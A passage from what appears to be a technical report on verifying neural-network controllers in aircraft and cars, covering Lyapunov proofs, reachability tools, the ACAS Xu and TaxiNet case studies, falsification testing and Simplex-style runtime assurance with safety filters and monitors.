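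A rigid aircraft also has twelve states (position, orientation and their rates of change), and modelling the engines, the actuators or the bending of the wings adds more. Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking a V of their kind is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But the time needed doesn't depend only on the number of states. They also certified a ten-state model of an epidemic, which has no neural controller, in 77 seconds.

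A simpler V can work better than a neural one. For the vehicle on the circular path, Ledesma Martin and Pauli also tried a neural controller with a quadratic V, a form control engineers have used for decades. When they extended the check beyond the training box, they certified more than twice as much area on average with the quadratic V as with the best neural V, in half the time.

### What the proof leaves out

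The proof applies to a set of equations that the aircraft may not follow. Ledesma Martin and Pauli check a model of their vehicle that advances in steps of 0.05 seconds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a stability benchmark in which a small neural network replaces the drone's own dynamics, so a solver's proof applies to that network. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), the controller for a levitated iron ball is learned from measured data, and the solver dReal confirmed its Lyapunov conditions over three states.

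If engineers can bound the error in their model, they can treat that error as a disturbance and prove that V falls despite it. Wei and colleagues do this with wind, but their proof for a two-kilogram drone holds only if the wind accelerates it by no more than 0.003 metres per second squared. That is about 0.03% of gravity and far less than a drone would meet outdoors. For the four-joint arm, the allowed disturbance is a force of 0.025 newtons, the weight of two and a half grams.

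Most of these controllers receive the true state, whereas a lane-keeping network receives a camera image. To include the camera in the proof, the engineer would need an equation for what it records at every offset, on every road and in all weather. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, lists vision systems and neural policies among the components that are hard to verify formally. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) took a step toward including sensors by giving the first formal certificate for a neural controller of a drone that senses its surroundings, in this case with six laser beams. Shi and colleagues later made the drone's certified region 164 times larger, but it still covers only about 0.1% of a small box of states.

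A practical way to avoid the camera problem is to limit the error in the estimated offset. On the sloping road, if the estimate is wrong by e, the next offset is 0.5x − 0.7e. The long-run deviation is then at most 1.4 times the largest error, so an estimator that is never more than 5 centimetres out keeps the car within 7 centimetres of the centre. The proof thus turns a limit on the car's deviation into a limit on the network's largest error, but a test set can show only how often the network exceeds that limit.

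A stability proof covers actuator limits and delay only if the engineer includes them in the equations. Many researchers include limits on force, as Shi and colleagues do for every system they test, but delay is easier to forget. In the earlier flat-road example with K = 0.5, V = x² falls at every step when there is no delay, but a delay of three steps sends the car out of its lane.

The proof also doesn't cover states outside the certified region. The loop may well recover from some of them, as the iron ball appears to, but the applicant can't claim that it will. Researchers usually exclude a small zone around the equilibrium too, because the fall in V there is too small for solvers to confirm. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes this as a common limitation and proposes a form of V that avoids it. In the work of Yarbrough and colleagues,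 the zone extends only a millionth of a unit. For the drone of Wei and colleagues, its radius is 0.12, in a box that extends 0.3 metres up and down. The drone provably returns to this zone around its hovering point, but might keep moving within it.

### Stable and still unsafe

With two steps of delay, the car in that example swings 30 centimetres past the centre before it settles. If roadworks have left a barrier 25 centimetres past the centre on that side, the car hits it, even though the loop is asymptotically stable and the proof is correct. The proof guarantees where the car ends up, but V can fall at every step while the car crosses a place it must not enter.

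Schoellig and colleagues point out that staying within the limits at one moment isn't enough either, because some permitted states lead unavoidably to forbidden ones. A car travelling at 30 metres a second, 80 centimetres from the centre of its lane and pointing five degrees outwards, is still within the 85-centimetre limit but will cross it in about two hundredths of a second. To prove safety, engineers look for an invariant set that lies entirely within the limits. A small enough level set of V will do. Control barrier functions serve the same purpose without requiring the state to settle anywhere, which suits a car that can safely move around within its lane.

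### Stability margins

Engineers who certify a conventional autopilot want to know how far it is from instability, because no model of the aircraft is exact. They treat the aircraft as linear near each combination of speed, altitude and weight, and calculate two margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's amplification could increase before the loop became unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop could tolerate, measured in degrees of one oscillation. The customary minimums in flight control are 6 decibels (a factor of two) and 45 degrees (an eighth of a cycle).

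For the delayed car on the flat road, K must stay below 1 with one step of delay, so K = 0.5 has a gain margin of two. Its phase margin is about 47 degrees, which corresponds to 1.6 further steps of delay, or 80 milliseconds at twenty pictures a second. The car therefore just meets both minimums. With two steps of delay, the gain margin is only 1.24 and the phase margin 18 degrees, so an engineer would reject that design.

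Both margins rely on the controller being linear, so that twice the offset produces twice the correction. A neural network can respond in proportion near the centre and much more sharply further out. Suppose it corrects by half the offset within 20 centimetres of the centre, but by 1.1 times the offset from 40 centimetres outwards, again with one step of delay. The two margins calculated at the centre are unchanged and still good. A car that starts 15 centimetres out settles quickly, but one that starts 40 centimetres out swings to 48 on the other side, then to 57, 69 and 82, and leaves the lane at the fourteenth step.

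Conventional autopilots also change their settings with speed and altitude, and engineers check the stability margins at many points. They can trust the points in between because the settings are designed to change smoothly. A trained network's output may change abruptly between checked points unless someone has bounded its slope. Without such a bound, checking margins at selected points can still find a bad network, but it can't prove that the loop is stable between those points.

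A Lyapunov proof can provide something similar for a nonlinear loop if it covers a range of plants. On the sloping road, V falls for any ratio between 0.2 and 2.2. If the network's own ratio stays between 0.41 and 1.09, the loop remains stable even when the steering is half or twice as effective as the model assumes. Wei and colleagues outline how to extend their check to unknown plant parameters in this way. To prove a tolerance for delay, the engineer has to add the earlier offsets to the state. Three steps of delay turn the one-state car into a four-state system, and the solver needs more computation.

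## How are dangerous disturbances and edge cases found or ruled out?

A car that keeps its lane in calm weather may leave it when a gust, a worn lane marking and a low sun coincide. An edge case is a rare condition, or combination of conditions, near the limits of the operational design domain. Engineers can try to prove that no permitted combination leads to a bad state, or they can search for one that does. A proof covers every case that the model of the system allows, including those nobody thought of. A search works on systems too complicated for a proof, such as a flight simulator with a camera, but finding no failure does not prove that none exists.

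### Following a whole set of states

A simulation follows a car from a single starting state. Reachability analysis follows a whole set of starting states at once. The reachable set contains every state the system can get to from those starting states under given disturbances. The method doesn't need the energy-like function of a Lyapunov proof, but it usually covers only a limited time, such as the next five seconds. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the usual procedure:

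1. Choose a set of starting states, such as every offset within 10 centimetres of the centre.
2. Compute limits on the network's output that hold for every state in the set.
3. Combine these limits with the plant's equations and the largest allowed disturbance, to get a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Check that this set contains no unsafe state, then repeat from step 2 with the new set.

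Finding the exact set of states a system can reach usually takes too much computation, so the tools compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it contains any, the result is inconclusive, because the real system may never reach them.

The extra size can grow quickly. On the sloping road, the slope turns an offset x into 1.2x and the controller steers by −0.7x, so the offset halves at every step. Suppose a tool bounds these two effects separately. From offsets within 10 centimetres, the slope can carry the car to 12 centimetres on either side, and the steering can move it by up to 7 centimetres either way. The tool doesn't account for the steering always opposing the offset, so it adds the two figures and gets a bound of 19 centimetres. The bounds for the next two steps are 36 and 69 centimetres, although the true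 offset is at most 2.5 and then 1.25 centimetres.

Splitting the starting set into small pieces reduces the problem but takes more computation. Keeping the steering as a function of the offset works better. If a tool can show that the network's output is always within 1 centimetre of −0.7x, the next offset is within 1 centimetre of 0.5x. The successive limits are then 6, 4 and 3 centimetres. The first new set lies inside the starting set, so the starting set is invariant and the proof holds for all time.

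Many tools enclose the reachable states in a box aligned with the coordinate axes, which can include states the system cannot reach. For example, a square turned by 45 degrees only fits in a box of twice its area. Akinwande and colleagues use such boxes, and think this is why a rival tool did better on vehicles that turn.

### What the tools can prove today

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition, ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round for neural-network controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The table gives some of the results, with a dash where the report lists none.

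| Benchmark | States | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.1 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | – | Not proved |
| The same robot, robust training | 4 | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 8 s |
| Four-rotor drone | 12 | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 58 min | – | Unknown |
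| Simple aeroplane | 12 | Violation, 7 s | Violation, 6 s | – | Violation, 2 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Unknown | – | – | Unknown |

In the second and third rows, CORA took about 180 times as long on the ordinary controller as on one trained on sets of states instead of single points. A manufacturer that intends to prove something about a network should therefore probably plan for the proof before training.

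No tool could prove the docking controller safe for the original range of starting speeds, although the system has only four state variables and its simulations look fine. The reachable set that CORA computed grew too large to prove safety. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety limit, under which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers halved the range of starting speeds.

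In another benchmark, related to the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, the result depends heavily on the assumed disturbance. The benchmark's networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may respond with one of several permitted accelerations. In one encounter, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that there is no near collision if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but found one if the pilot always chooses the worst.

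The networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Some tools got faster in 2026, but the set of solved problems barely changed from 2025. Newer methods may do better. Akinwande and colleagues converted 12 instances from the 2025 competition to discrete time steps. Their tool produced results for 10 of them, and the best existing tool in their comparison produced results for eight. All of these problems are still far smaller than those involving a network that processes full-size camera images.

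### ACAS Xu: working backwards from a collision

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for drones, and advises them to turn left or right. Its 45 neural networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons, approximate an early version of its table in about a thousandth of the space. The system picks a network based on the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude.

These networks became a standard test for verification tools, but most researchers checked one output at a time. A typical property is that the network orders a turn when another aircraft, the intruder, is directly ahead and approaching. A network can satisfy this property and still cause a collision, because its advice may change a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the closed loop avoids collisions.

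The task is as easy as it could reasonably be. The sensors are perfect, the drone follows all advice immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies only in a straight line. A real system would have to cope with much more, so it should at least be safe under these assumptions.

The method starts from the near collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart horizontally and at the same altitude. It divides these into 1,267,200 small sets by position, speed, heading, previous advice and whether the altitude gap was closing. For each set, it computes exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks to see whether they would have given the advice that leads to the near collision, and discards the states where they would not. It repeats these steps, going back one more second each time.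 If no states are left, that near collision can't happen. If it traces a near collision back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a dangerous encounter.

Bak and Tran rounded the state to a grid before passing it to a network, to keep the number of network runs finite. When they found an encounter that ended in a collision, they replayed it on the original system, without rounding. If the original system avoided the collision, they halved the grid spacing and tried again.

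The proof failed. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the method usually took less than a minute to find an encounter in which the original networks also allow a near collision. They describe four such encounters in detail:

| Drone's speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed (feet per second) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the drone is too slow to get clear |
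| 114 | 1,100 | The drone has already cleared the intruder's path, and the system turns it back |
| 964 | 1,198 | The system keeps ordering a right turn in the last few seconds, when a different choice would probably have avoided the collision |
| 111 | 390 | After more than two minutes, the advice switches from left to right a few seconds before the collision |

The second case is the most troubling. Based on the starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran report, the two aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if the drone had flown straight. With the advice, they came within 254 feet. In the fourth case, the switch coincides with a jump in one of the inputs. The intruder's bearing changes from −180 to 180 degrees, which is the same direction but a very different numerical input to the network.

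Bak and Tran did prove safety for a narrower range of speeds. The version with rounded inputs is safe if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but not at 950 to 1,000. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. It doesn't cover the original networks, and it checks for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,200 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. They note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

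These results concern an early prototype and don't show that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe. The encounters may also be very rare. In two of them the intruder flies at nearly the speed of sound, and no advice can save a slow drone from every fast aircraft. Regulators have accepted collision-avoidance systems that reduce the overall number of collisions, even if they cause a few. But an applicant would want to know about a case like the second encounter, which an average over simulated encounters can easily hide.

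Random simulation would have been a poor substitute. In each batch of 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude, Bak and Tran found 17 near collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, they found about one near collision per 14 batches. The fastest drone in any of these failures flew at 452 feet per second, far below the 964 in the table.

### TaxiNet: what a camera adds

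ACAS Xu receives a few numbers, for which engineers have equations. TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing, receives a picture from a camera on the wing of a taxiing aircraft. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle, and a simple controller uses these estimates to steer. Engineers lack a similar equation for what the camera records. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), a paper on camera-guided landing, derives one from the geometry of a perspective camera.

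Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network makes each mistake, so they didn't have to model the images. To fill in the table, they divided the taxiway into five bands and the heading into left, straight and right, then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled pictures. For example, when the aircraft pointed straight ahead, the network reported straight 67.5% of the time, left 30.4% and right 2.1%. Overall, it identified the correct band in 62% of pictures and the correct heading in 70%.

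A program called a probabilistic model checker then combined these error rates with a simplified model of the controller and the aircraft. It calculated the probability that the aircraft moves more than 8 metres from the centreline, and so leaves the taxiway, or turns by more than 35 degrees. With the error rates and model that Păsăreanu and colleagues published, an aircraft that starts on the centreline, pointing straight along it, leaves the taxiway within ten steps about 8% of the time and turns too far nearly another 10% of the time.

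Almost all of these departures are off the right-hand side. The network often mistakes a straight heading for a left one, so the controller turns right. Once the aircraft points right, the network classifies its heading correctly in only 52% of pictures, compared with 96% when it points left. The overall accuracy of 70% does not show this imbalance, which the control loop turns into a drift to the right.

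Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that rejects suspicious pictures, which reduced the probability of both failures. The check rejected 18% of pictures. After each rejection the system took another picture, and it stopped after ten rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, ten in a row would happen about three times in 100 million, but fog could easily cause all ten.

The main result likewise assumes that errors are independent and that the pictures in service resemble the 11,108 in the test set. If errors cluster together, the real risk could be much higher. The figures are estimates from a limited sample. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for them, but their tool could handle only the shortest runs within two hours.

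### Proofs with an image generator

Other researchers replace the camera with a neural network that generates pictures, and run the reachability analysis through both networks. The generator takes the aircraft's position and a few extra numbers that vary the picture. For TaxiNet, the pictures are 8 by 16 pixels, small enough for the tools to handle.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applied this to a car that must stop before an obstacle. The study divided all combinations of distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres a second into 10,000 cells. An earlier method could not determine whether 38% of the cells were safe. With the same image generator, the new method resolved all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding a crash in the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

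Most of those crashes would happen with any controller. In the benchmark's equations, full braking slows the car at 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. In nearly a third of the grid's states, no controller could stop the car in time. The useful result for an authority is the boundary of the safe region, because designers can use it to determine how early the car has to detect the obstacle.

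Akinwande and colleagues also tested colour images, using their own generator. They proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498, while 1,825 were still undecided, nearly all because the analysis had not reached them yet. This test used a simpler distance-estimating network than the original benchmark, with an average error of 38 centimetres compared with 17 for the original type. But in about ten hours of computing, their method verified 120 cells with the simpler network and only ten with the more accurate one. A manufacturer might therefore reasonably choose the less accurate network if its errors are small enough for the control loop and the manufacturer can prove more about it.

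### Searching for failures

When a proof is out of reach, engineers can search for failures by simulation. Falsification turns the safety requirement into a number that measures how close a run came to violating it. For the car in its lane, with offsets xₖ in centimetres, the score could be:

r = min over k of (85 − |xₖ|)

A score of 20 means the car came within 20 centimetres of the limit, and a negative score means it left the lane. An optimiser then searches for the disturbances, such as the gust at each step, that make r as small as possible. The search needs no information about how the network works. It can begin with random gusts, keep those that brought the car closest to the limit, and vary them.

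The sloping road example shows why this helps. The steering can move the car by at most 10 centimetres a step. Suppose each gust can push it by up to 8 centimetres. Random gusts mostly cancel, so the car stays near the centre in almost every run. If every gust pushes the same way, the car is 15 centimetres off centre after four steps, which is more than the steering can correct against that wind, and it crosses the 85-centimetre limit at step 19. A random search would rarely find this sequence, but an optimiser can find it gradually because each additional gust in the same direction improves the score.

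The optimiser helps more when failures are rarer. In the braking example, Akinwande and colleagues found most of the failing runs by random sampling. Random sampling would be a poor way to search for the ACAS Xu encounters because they are rarer.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) applied the falsification toolkit VerifAI to TaxiNet. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The toolkit chose conditions such as the starting position and heading, and the X-Plane flight simulator ran each case for 30 seconds with TaxiNet in control. The search found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. The Berkeley researchers who ran the first tests didn't know which images Boeing had used for training, so an authority could in principle run such a search without access to the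 developer's data.

An optimiser that cares only about the score may come back with a hurricane. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for ACAS X, looks for the most likely failure. Engineers supply a probability model p(w) for the disturbance, and the search solves:

maximise Σ log p(wₖ), over all disturbance sequences that end in a failure

Until the search finds a failure, it also gets a penalty that grows with the distance from failure, which guides it as the falsification score does. Engineers often use reinforcement learning as the optimiser, so one learning program searches for failures in the system that another produced.

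Suppose gusts are independent and follow a bell curve around zero. A sequence of gusts then becomes less likely as the sum of their squares rises. On the sloping road, a single push of 50 centimetres, whose square is 2,500, would take the car to the point where the steering can no longer bring it back. Sixteen gusts of 8 centimetres would do the same, but their squares add up to only 1,024. The steady wind is therefore more likely, so the search would select it. It would also worry an engineer more.

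The likelihood is only as accurate as p(w). If each gust independently pushed left or right with equal chance, 19 in the same direction would happen about once in 260,000 sequences. Real wind often blows the same way for several seconds, so the true probability could be thousands of times higher. Adaptive stress testing also finds only one or a few likely failures and doesn't add up the probabilities of all the others, so an applicant who needs a failure rate has to estimate it separately.

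### Is the simulator close enough to the real world?

Every result in this section depends on a model of the world, and the main objection to these methods is that the real aircraft or car may meet something the model leaves out. For example, a proof that covers every picture an image generator can produce doesn't cover a flooded taxiway if the generator can't produce a picture of one.

The complete proof for the braking car used the older image generator, whose pictures score only 0.449 on a measure of similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. Akinwande and colleagues built a better generator that scores 0.713, but their complete proof does not cover it. The originals came from a driving simulator, and nothing formally connects either generator to a real camera.

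More realistic simulators also have gaps. Theocharous and colleagues create artificial near-collisions from recordings of real streets, which makes the images look convincing. But the software can draw a vehicle well only from angles that the recording covers, so it discards vehicles that would have to appear from other angles. It also leaves out rear-end collisions by design. A search in such a simulator can't find failures that depend on the excluded vehicles or collisions.

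These gaps weaken a proof more than they weaken a failure found by search. Engineers can check such a failure by replaying it in a better simulator or on a test track, and Bak and Tran replayed theirs on the original networks. If the failure turns out to be false, the engineers have only lost some time. Akinwande and colleagues cite work on a two-armed robot in which failures found in a learned simulator also occurred in reality, which is some evidence that such failures carry over. Engineers can't check a proof this way because they can't replay every case it covers.

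Engineers can also test whether a detail matters before they leave it out. In the VerifAI study, the researchers at first varied a tyre mark on the runway, then dropped it because it had a negligible effect on TaxiNet. This works only for details that somebody has thought of. To account for errors in the plant's equations, engineers can add an extra disturbance, as in a Lyapunov proof.

A more modest approach is to state what the model assumes and check those assumptions in service. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose that each learned component come with a written contract listing the conditions under which it should work, such as light, sensor quality and delay, and the requirements its output should then meet. For the braking car, the contract might require a distance estimate accurate to within half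 a metre in daylight. Engineers could then prove the loop safe for any error within that limit, as on the sloping road. At dusk, the component should report that its estimate is no longer reliable, and another part of the car must then stop the vehicle safely.

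## What takes over when the learned controller fails?

In an architecture called runtime assurance, a trusted monitor checks an untrusted controller while the system operates, and overrides it before the system crosses a safety limit. Engineers accept that a learned controller will sometimes be wrong, and try to prove that the simpler parts around it will still prevent an accident.

### A controller, a monitor and a backup

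The best-known form is the Simplex architecture. Engineers first developed it to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while a machine was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its main parts:

- The primary controller does the normal work. It may be a neural network, other complex software or a human.
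- The backup controller does something simple that keeps the system safe, such as braking hard.
- The monitor checks how close the system is to a safety limit.
- The switch sends one of the two controllers' commands to the plant.

At each step, the monitor predicts the state that the primary controller's latest command would lead to. If the backup could still keep the system safe starting from that state, the switch lets the command through. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

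The proof of safety is a short induction. The car starts in a state from which the backup can save it, and every later step either leads to another such state or puts the backup in control. The proof doesn't involve the network's weights, so it doesn't get harder as the network grows, and engineers needn't repeat it when they retrain the network. Zheng and colleagues chose a Simplex architecture for the same reason, to protect vehicles whose models are far too large to verify.

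### Switching while the car can still stop

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which is still within its limits but can no longer avoid a crash. The monitor must therefore check whether the backup can still recover.

For a car approaching an obstacle, that depends on its stopping distance:

d = v × t + v² / (2b)

Here v is the speed, t is the latency before the brakes act, and b is the deceleration. At 20 metres a second with a latency of 0.2 seconds, the distances are:

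| Road | Deceleration (metres per second squared) | Distance before the brakes act | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 6 | 4 m | 33 m | 37 m |
| Wet | 3 | 4 m | 67 m | 71 m |

A monitor tuned for the dry road switches to the backup 37 metres from the obstacle. On the wet road, the car hits the obstacle at 14 metres a second (about 51 kilometres an hour). The monitor, the switch and the brakes all worked as designed, but the switching rule was set for a dry road.

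Tuning the monitor for the wet road causes needless interventions instead. Suppose the learned controller normally brakes at a comfortable 4 metres per second squared, so it starts braking 50 metres from the obstacle. The monitor would override it at 71 metres on every dry-road stop. Engineers could avoid this by measuring the road's grip, but the switching rule would then depend on that measurement, which would need the same level of assurance as the rest of the monitor.

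Hu and colleagues measured a similar trade-off with the software they added to a learned driving planner. If every candidate path comes too close to another vehicle's predicted position, the car follows the centre of its route as a backup. They first checked each path against only the most likely forecast for each vehicle. Checking against every forecast with a probability of at least 10% raised the share of situations with no acceptable path from 11.2% to 22.6%, but they kept the weaker check.

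In some states, no backup is safe. If the sensors detect an obstacle only from 60 metres away, the car cannot stop in time from 20 metres a second on the wet road, whatever switching rule it uses. The monitor has to act earlier and keep the speed below about 18 metres a second whenever the road may be wet. Hobbs and colleagues call this property viability, meaning that the system must never take an action that leaves it without a safe one later.

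### What engineers still have to prove

Engineers have to show that the backup keeps the system safe from every state in which it may take over, that the monitor judges those states correctly despite sensor errors, and that the switch works in time. These tasks are much easier than proving a large network safe. A braking law may fit on one line, and engineers can analyze it with Lyapunov functions or reachable sets without bounding a network's output.

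Some backups are also too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the backup's plans during operation. Before accepting a command from the primary controller, the system asks the backup for a complete plan from the resulting state to a safe end, such as a stop. If the plan passes the check, the system stores it and accepts the command. Otherwise, it follows the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions within groups of F-16s even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands. For a car in traffic, a stored plan can become unsafe if the forecast behind it is wrong, for example if a pedestrian steps onto the path after the check.

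The network's own reliability still matters. Suppose the backup has to take over once in every 10 hours of flight and fails to recover the aircraft in one of every 100,000 takeovers. That failure then happens about once in a million hours. To meet the objective of once in a billion hours with the same backup, the network can need the backup no more than once in 10,000 hours. This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent, but a gust that makes the network fail may also make recovery harder. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance doesn't replace having some confidence in the primary controller.

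They also advise against using it where a simple controller would be enough, because the monitor, backup and switch add cost and parts that can fail.

### Filters that adjust the command

A Simplex switch can take a car from no braking to full braking in one step. If it returns control to the learned controller as soon as the car is safe again, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. This is called chatter, and it can wear out the actuators. Engineers can reduce it by keeping the backup in control until a further condition is met. Another solution is a safety filter, which changes the command only as much as necessary to keep the car safe.

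The filter needs a function h(x) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. For a car at distance d from an obstacle, with brakes that can deliver 6 metres per second squared, a suitable function is:

h = d − v² / 12

This is the distance that would be left after a full stop, ignoring latency. The simpler choice h = d doesn't work because braking changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards, so the rate of change of d at any given moment does not depend on the braking command.

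The filter then keeps the rate of change of h above a limit:

dh/dt ≥ −a × h

The rule lets h fall no faster than a × h, where a is a positive number the engineers choose. This means h may fall quickly far from the obstacle, only slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all at zero. If the system starts in a safe state, h at time t can't be lower than h(0) × e^(−at), so it never becomes negative and the system stays safe. The safe states therefore form an invariant set. If every safe state has an available command that satisfies the rule, h is a control barrier function.

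For the car, the rule gives a minimum braking command u:

u ≥ 6 × (1 − a × h / v)

The table shows the minimum for a car that is still travelling at 20 metres a second at each distance.

| Distance to the obstacle | h | Minimum braking if a = 1 | Minimum braking if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 36.7 m | None | 0.5 |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | 1 | 3.5 |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | 4 | 5 |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | 6 | 6 |

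Reducing a makes the filter intervene earlier and more gradually. The minimum never exceeds 6 while h is positive, so the brakes can always deliver it.

At every step, the filter solves a small optimisation:

minimise (u − u_network)², subject to the rule above and the limits of the brakes

When only the brakes are being controlled, the filter sends the larger of the network's command and the minimum. If the minimum is 4, the filter raises a command of 2 to 4 and leaves a command of 5 unchanged. When steering is controlled as well, the filter looks for the combination of braking and steering closest to the network's commands that satisfies every limit. Such a filter can give a reinforcement-learning controller the closed-loop guarantee that, according to Schoellig and colleagues, it lacks by itself.

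A robust version has to work for every disturbance within stated bounds. Suppose a downhill slope can push the car forward by up to 1 metre per second squared. The brakes can then count on only 5 of their 6, so the function becomes h = d − v²/10 and the rule becomes:

u ≥ 1 + 5 × (1 − a × h / v)

At 20 metres a second, the car now needs 40 metres to brake instead of 33. In this example, the filter only has to check the strongest push. With several disturbances at once, there are infinitely many combinations, but Hobbs and colleagues show that if the possible disturbances form a shape with flat sides, the filter only has to check the shape's corners.

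A suitable h is easy to write down for a car and an obstacle, but finding one is the main difficulty for an aircraft with a dozen states and limited controls, much as finding V is in a Lyapunov proof.

### Recognising inputs outside the domain

All these monitors need the distance to the obstacle. If a monitor gets that distance from the network it is supposed to check, it will miss any lorry that the network misses. Running a second copy of the same network doesn't help, because both copies share the same design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor to reduce such shared failures. For example, the car could measure the distance by radar. Engineers would still have to look for common causes of failure, such as a loss of power that disables both the camera and the radar.

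Engineers can also monitor the network's inputs to detect pictures outside its operational design domain. One method measures how far a picture is from the training pictures, usually by comparing the network's internal values. Another trains a second network to reconstruct familiar pictures and treats a poor reconstruction as a warning. A third runs several differently trained networks and compares their answers. Each method produces a score, and the engineers choose the threshold for an alarm.

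False alarms are a serious problem in a control loop. Researchers often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of ordinary pictures, then report how many unusual ones it misses. At twenty pictures a second, rejecting 5% of the ordinary ones means one false alarm every second. The check that Păsăreanu and colleagues added to TaxiNet rejected 18% of pictures.

Pictures outside the domain are rare, so most alarms are false even if the monitor is fairly good. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is outside the domain, and the monitor rejects 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 pictures, it correctly rejects 95 and wrongly rejects 4,995, so 98% of its alarms are false.

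The system could wait for ten alarms in a row before it acts. This would remove nearly all the isolated false alarms, but not those caused by a long shadow that appears in every picture. It would also delay the system's response by half a second, increasing the stopping distance on the dry road from 37 metres to 47.

A better response may be to slow down at the first alarms and stop only if they continue. At 14 metres a second, the car can stop within about 35 metres even on the wet road. Slowing down delays the passengers a little if the alarm is false and gives the backup more room to stop if it is real.

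Even a perfect monitor of this kind wouldn't catch every mistake, because it detects unfamiliar inputs rather than wrong outputs. The network can misread a picture that looks ordinary, and the monitor would also flag unusual pictures that the network handles correctly. The system therefore still needs a separate check on the state of the car.

### A simpler controller, a human or a stop

The backup may be a simpler controller that does the job less well, such as a lane-keeping system that uses radar and a map and drives slowly. Hobbs and colleagues call this a reversionary controller. They distinguish it from a recovery controller, which handles the emergency and then returns control. In the traditional Simplex design, the backup stays in control permanently, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019). That paper adds a way to return control to the network and retrains the network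 on the situations that triggered the switch. Its case studies include a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. Because the retraining happens in service, this is learning AI in the FAA's terms, so approval would be harder even though the safety argument doesn't depend on the network's weights.

Handing over to a human takes longer. Pai's braking system allowed a pilot three seconds to react. A driver who takes that long at 20 metres a second travels 60 metres before braking, which brings the stopping distance to 97 metres on the dry road and 131 on the wet one. A driver who has been reading or sleeping may need much longer to react. Human takeover therefore suits problems that the system can predict, such as snow forecast for the next stretch of motorway. For a hazard that develops within a few seconds, the system has to act first and involve the human afterwards. It also needs an automatic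 fallback in case nobody responds.

That fallback usually aims for a minimal risk condition, a stable and safer state that an automated system must reach when it can't continue. Road vehicles and helicopter-like aircraft can come to rest. A fixed-wing aeroplane can't stop in the air, but Hobbs and colleagues suggest it could fly in a safe circle, and a spacecraft could enter a safe orbit. These states may be safe only temporarily. The circling aeroplane eventually runs out of fuel, and a patient's blood sugar rises after an insulin pump stops delivering.

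A car whose neural network fails needs a safe place to stop. If it stops in a motorway lane, it no longer needs the network, but the traffic behind may hit it. Reaching the hard shoulder is safer, but requires working steering and enough perception to detect whether the shoulder is clear. Engineers therefore have to decide which sensors the car may rely on for this manoeuvre after the main network has failed.

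### Ground-collision avoidance in fighters

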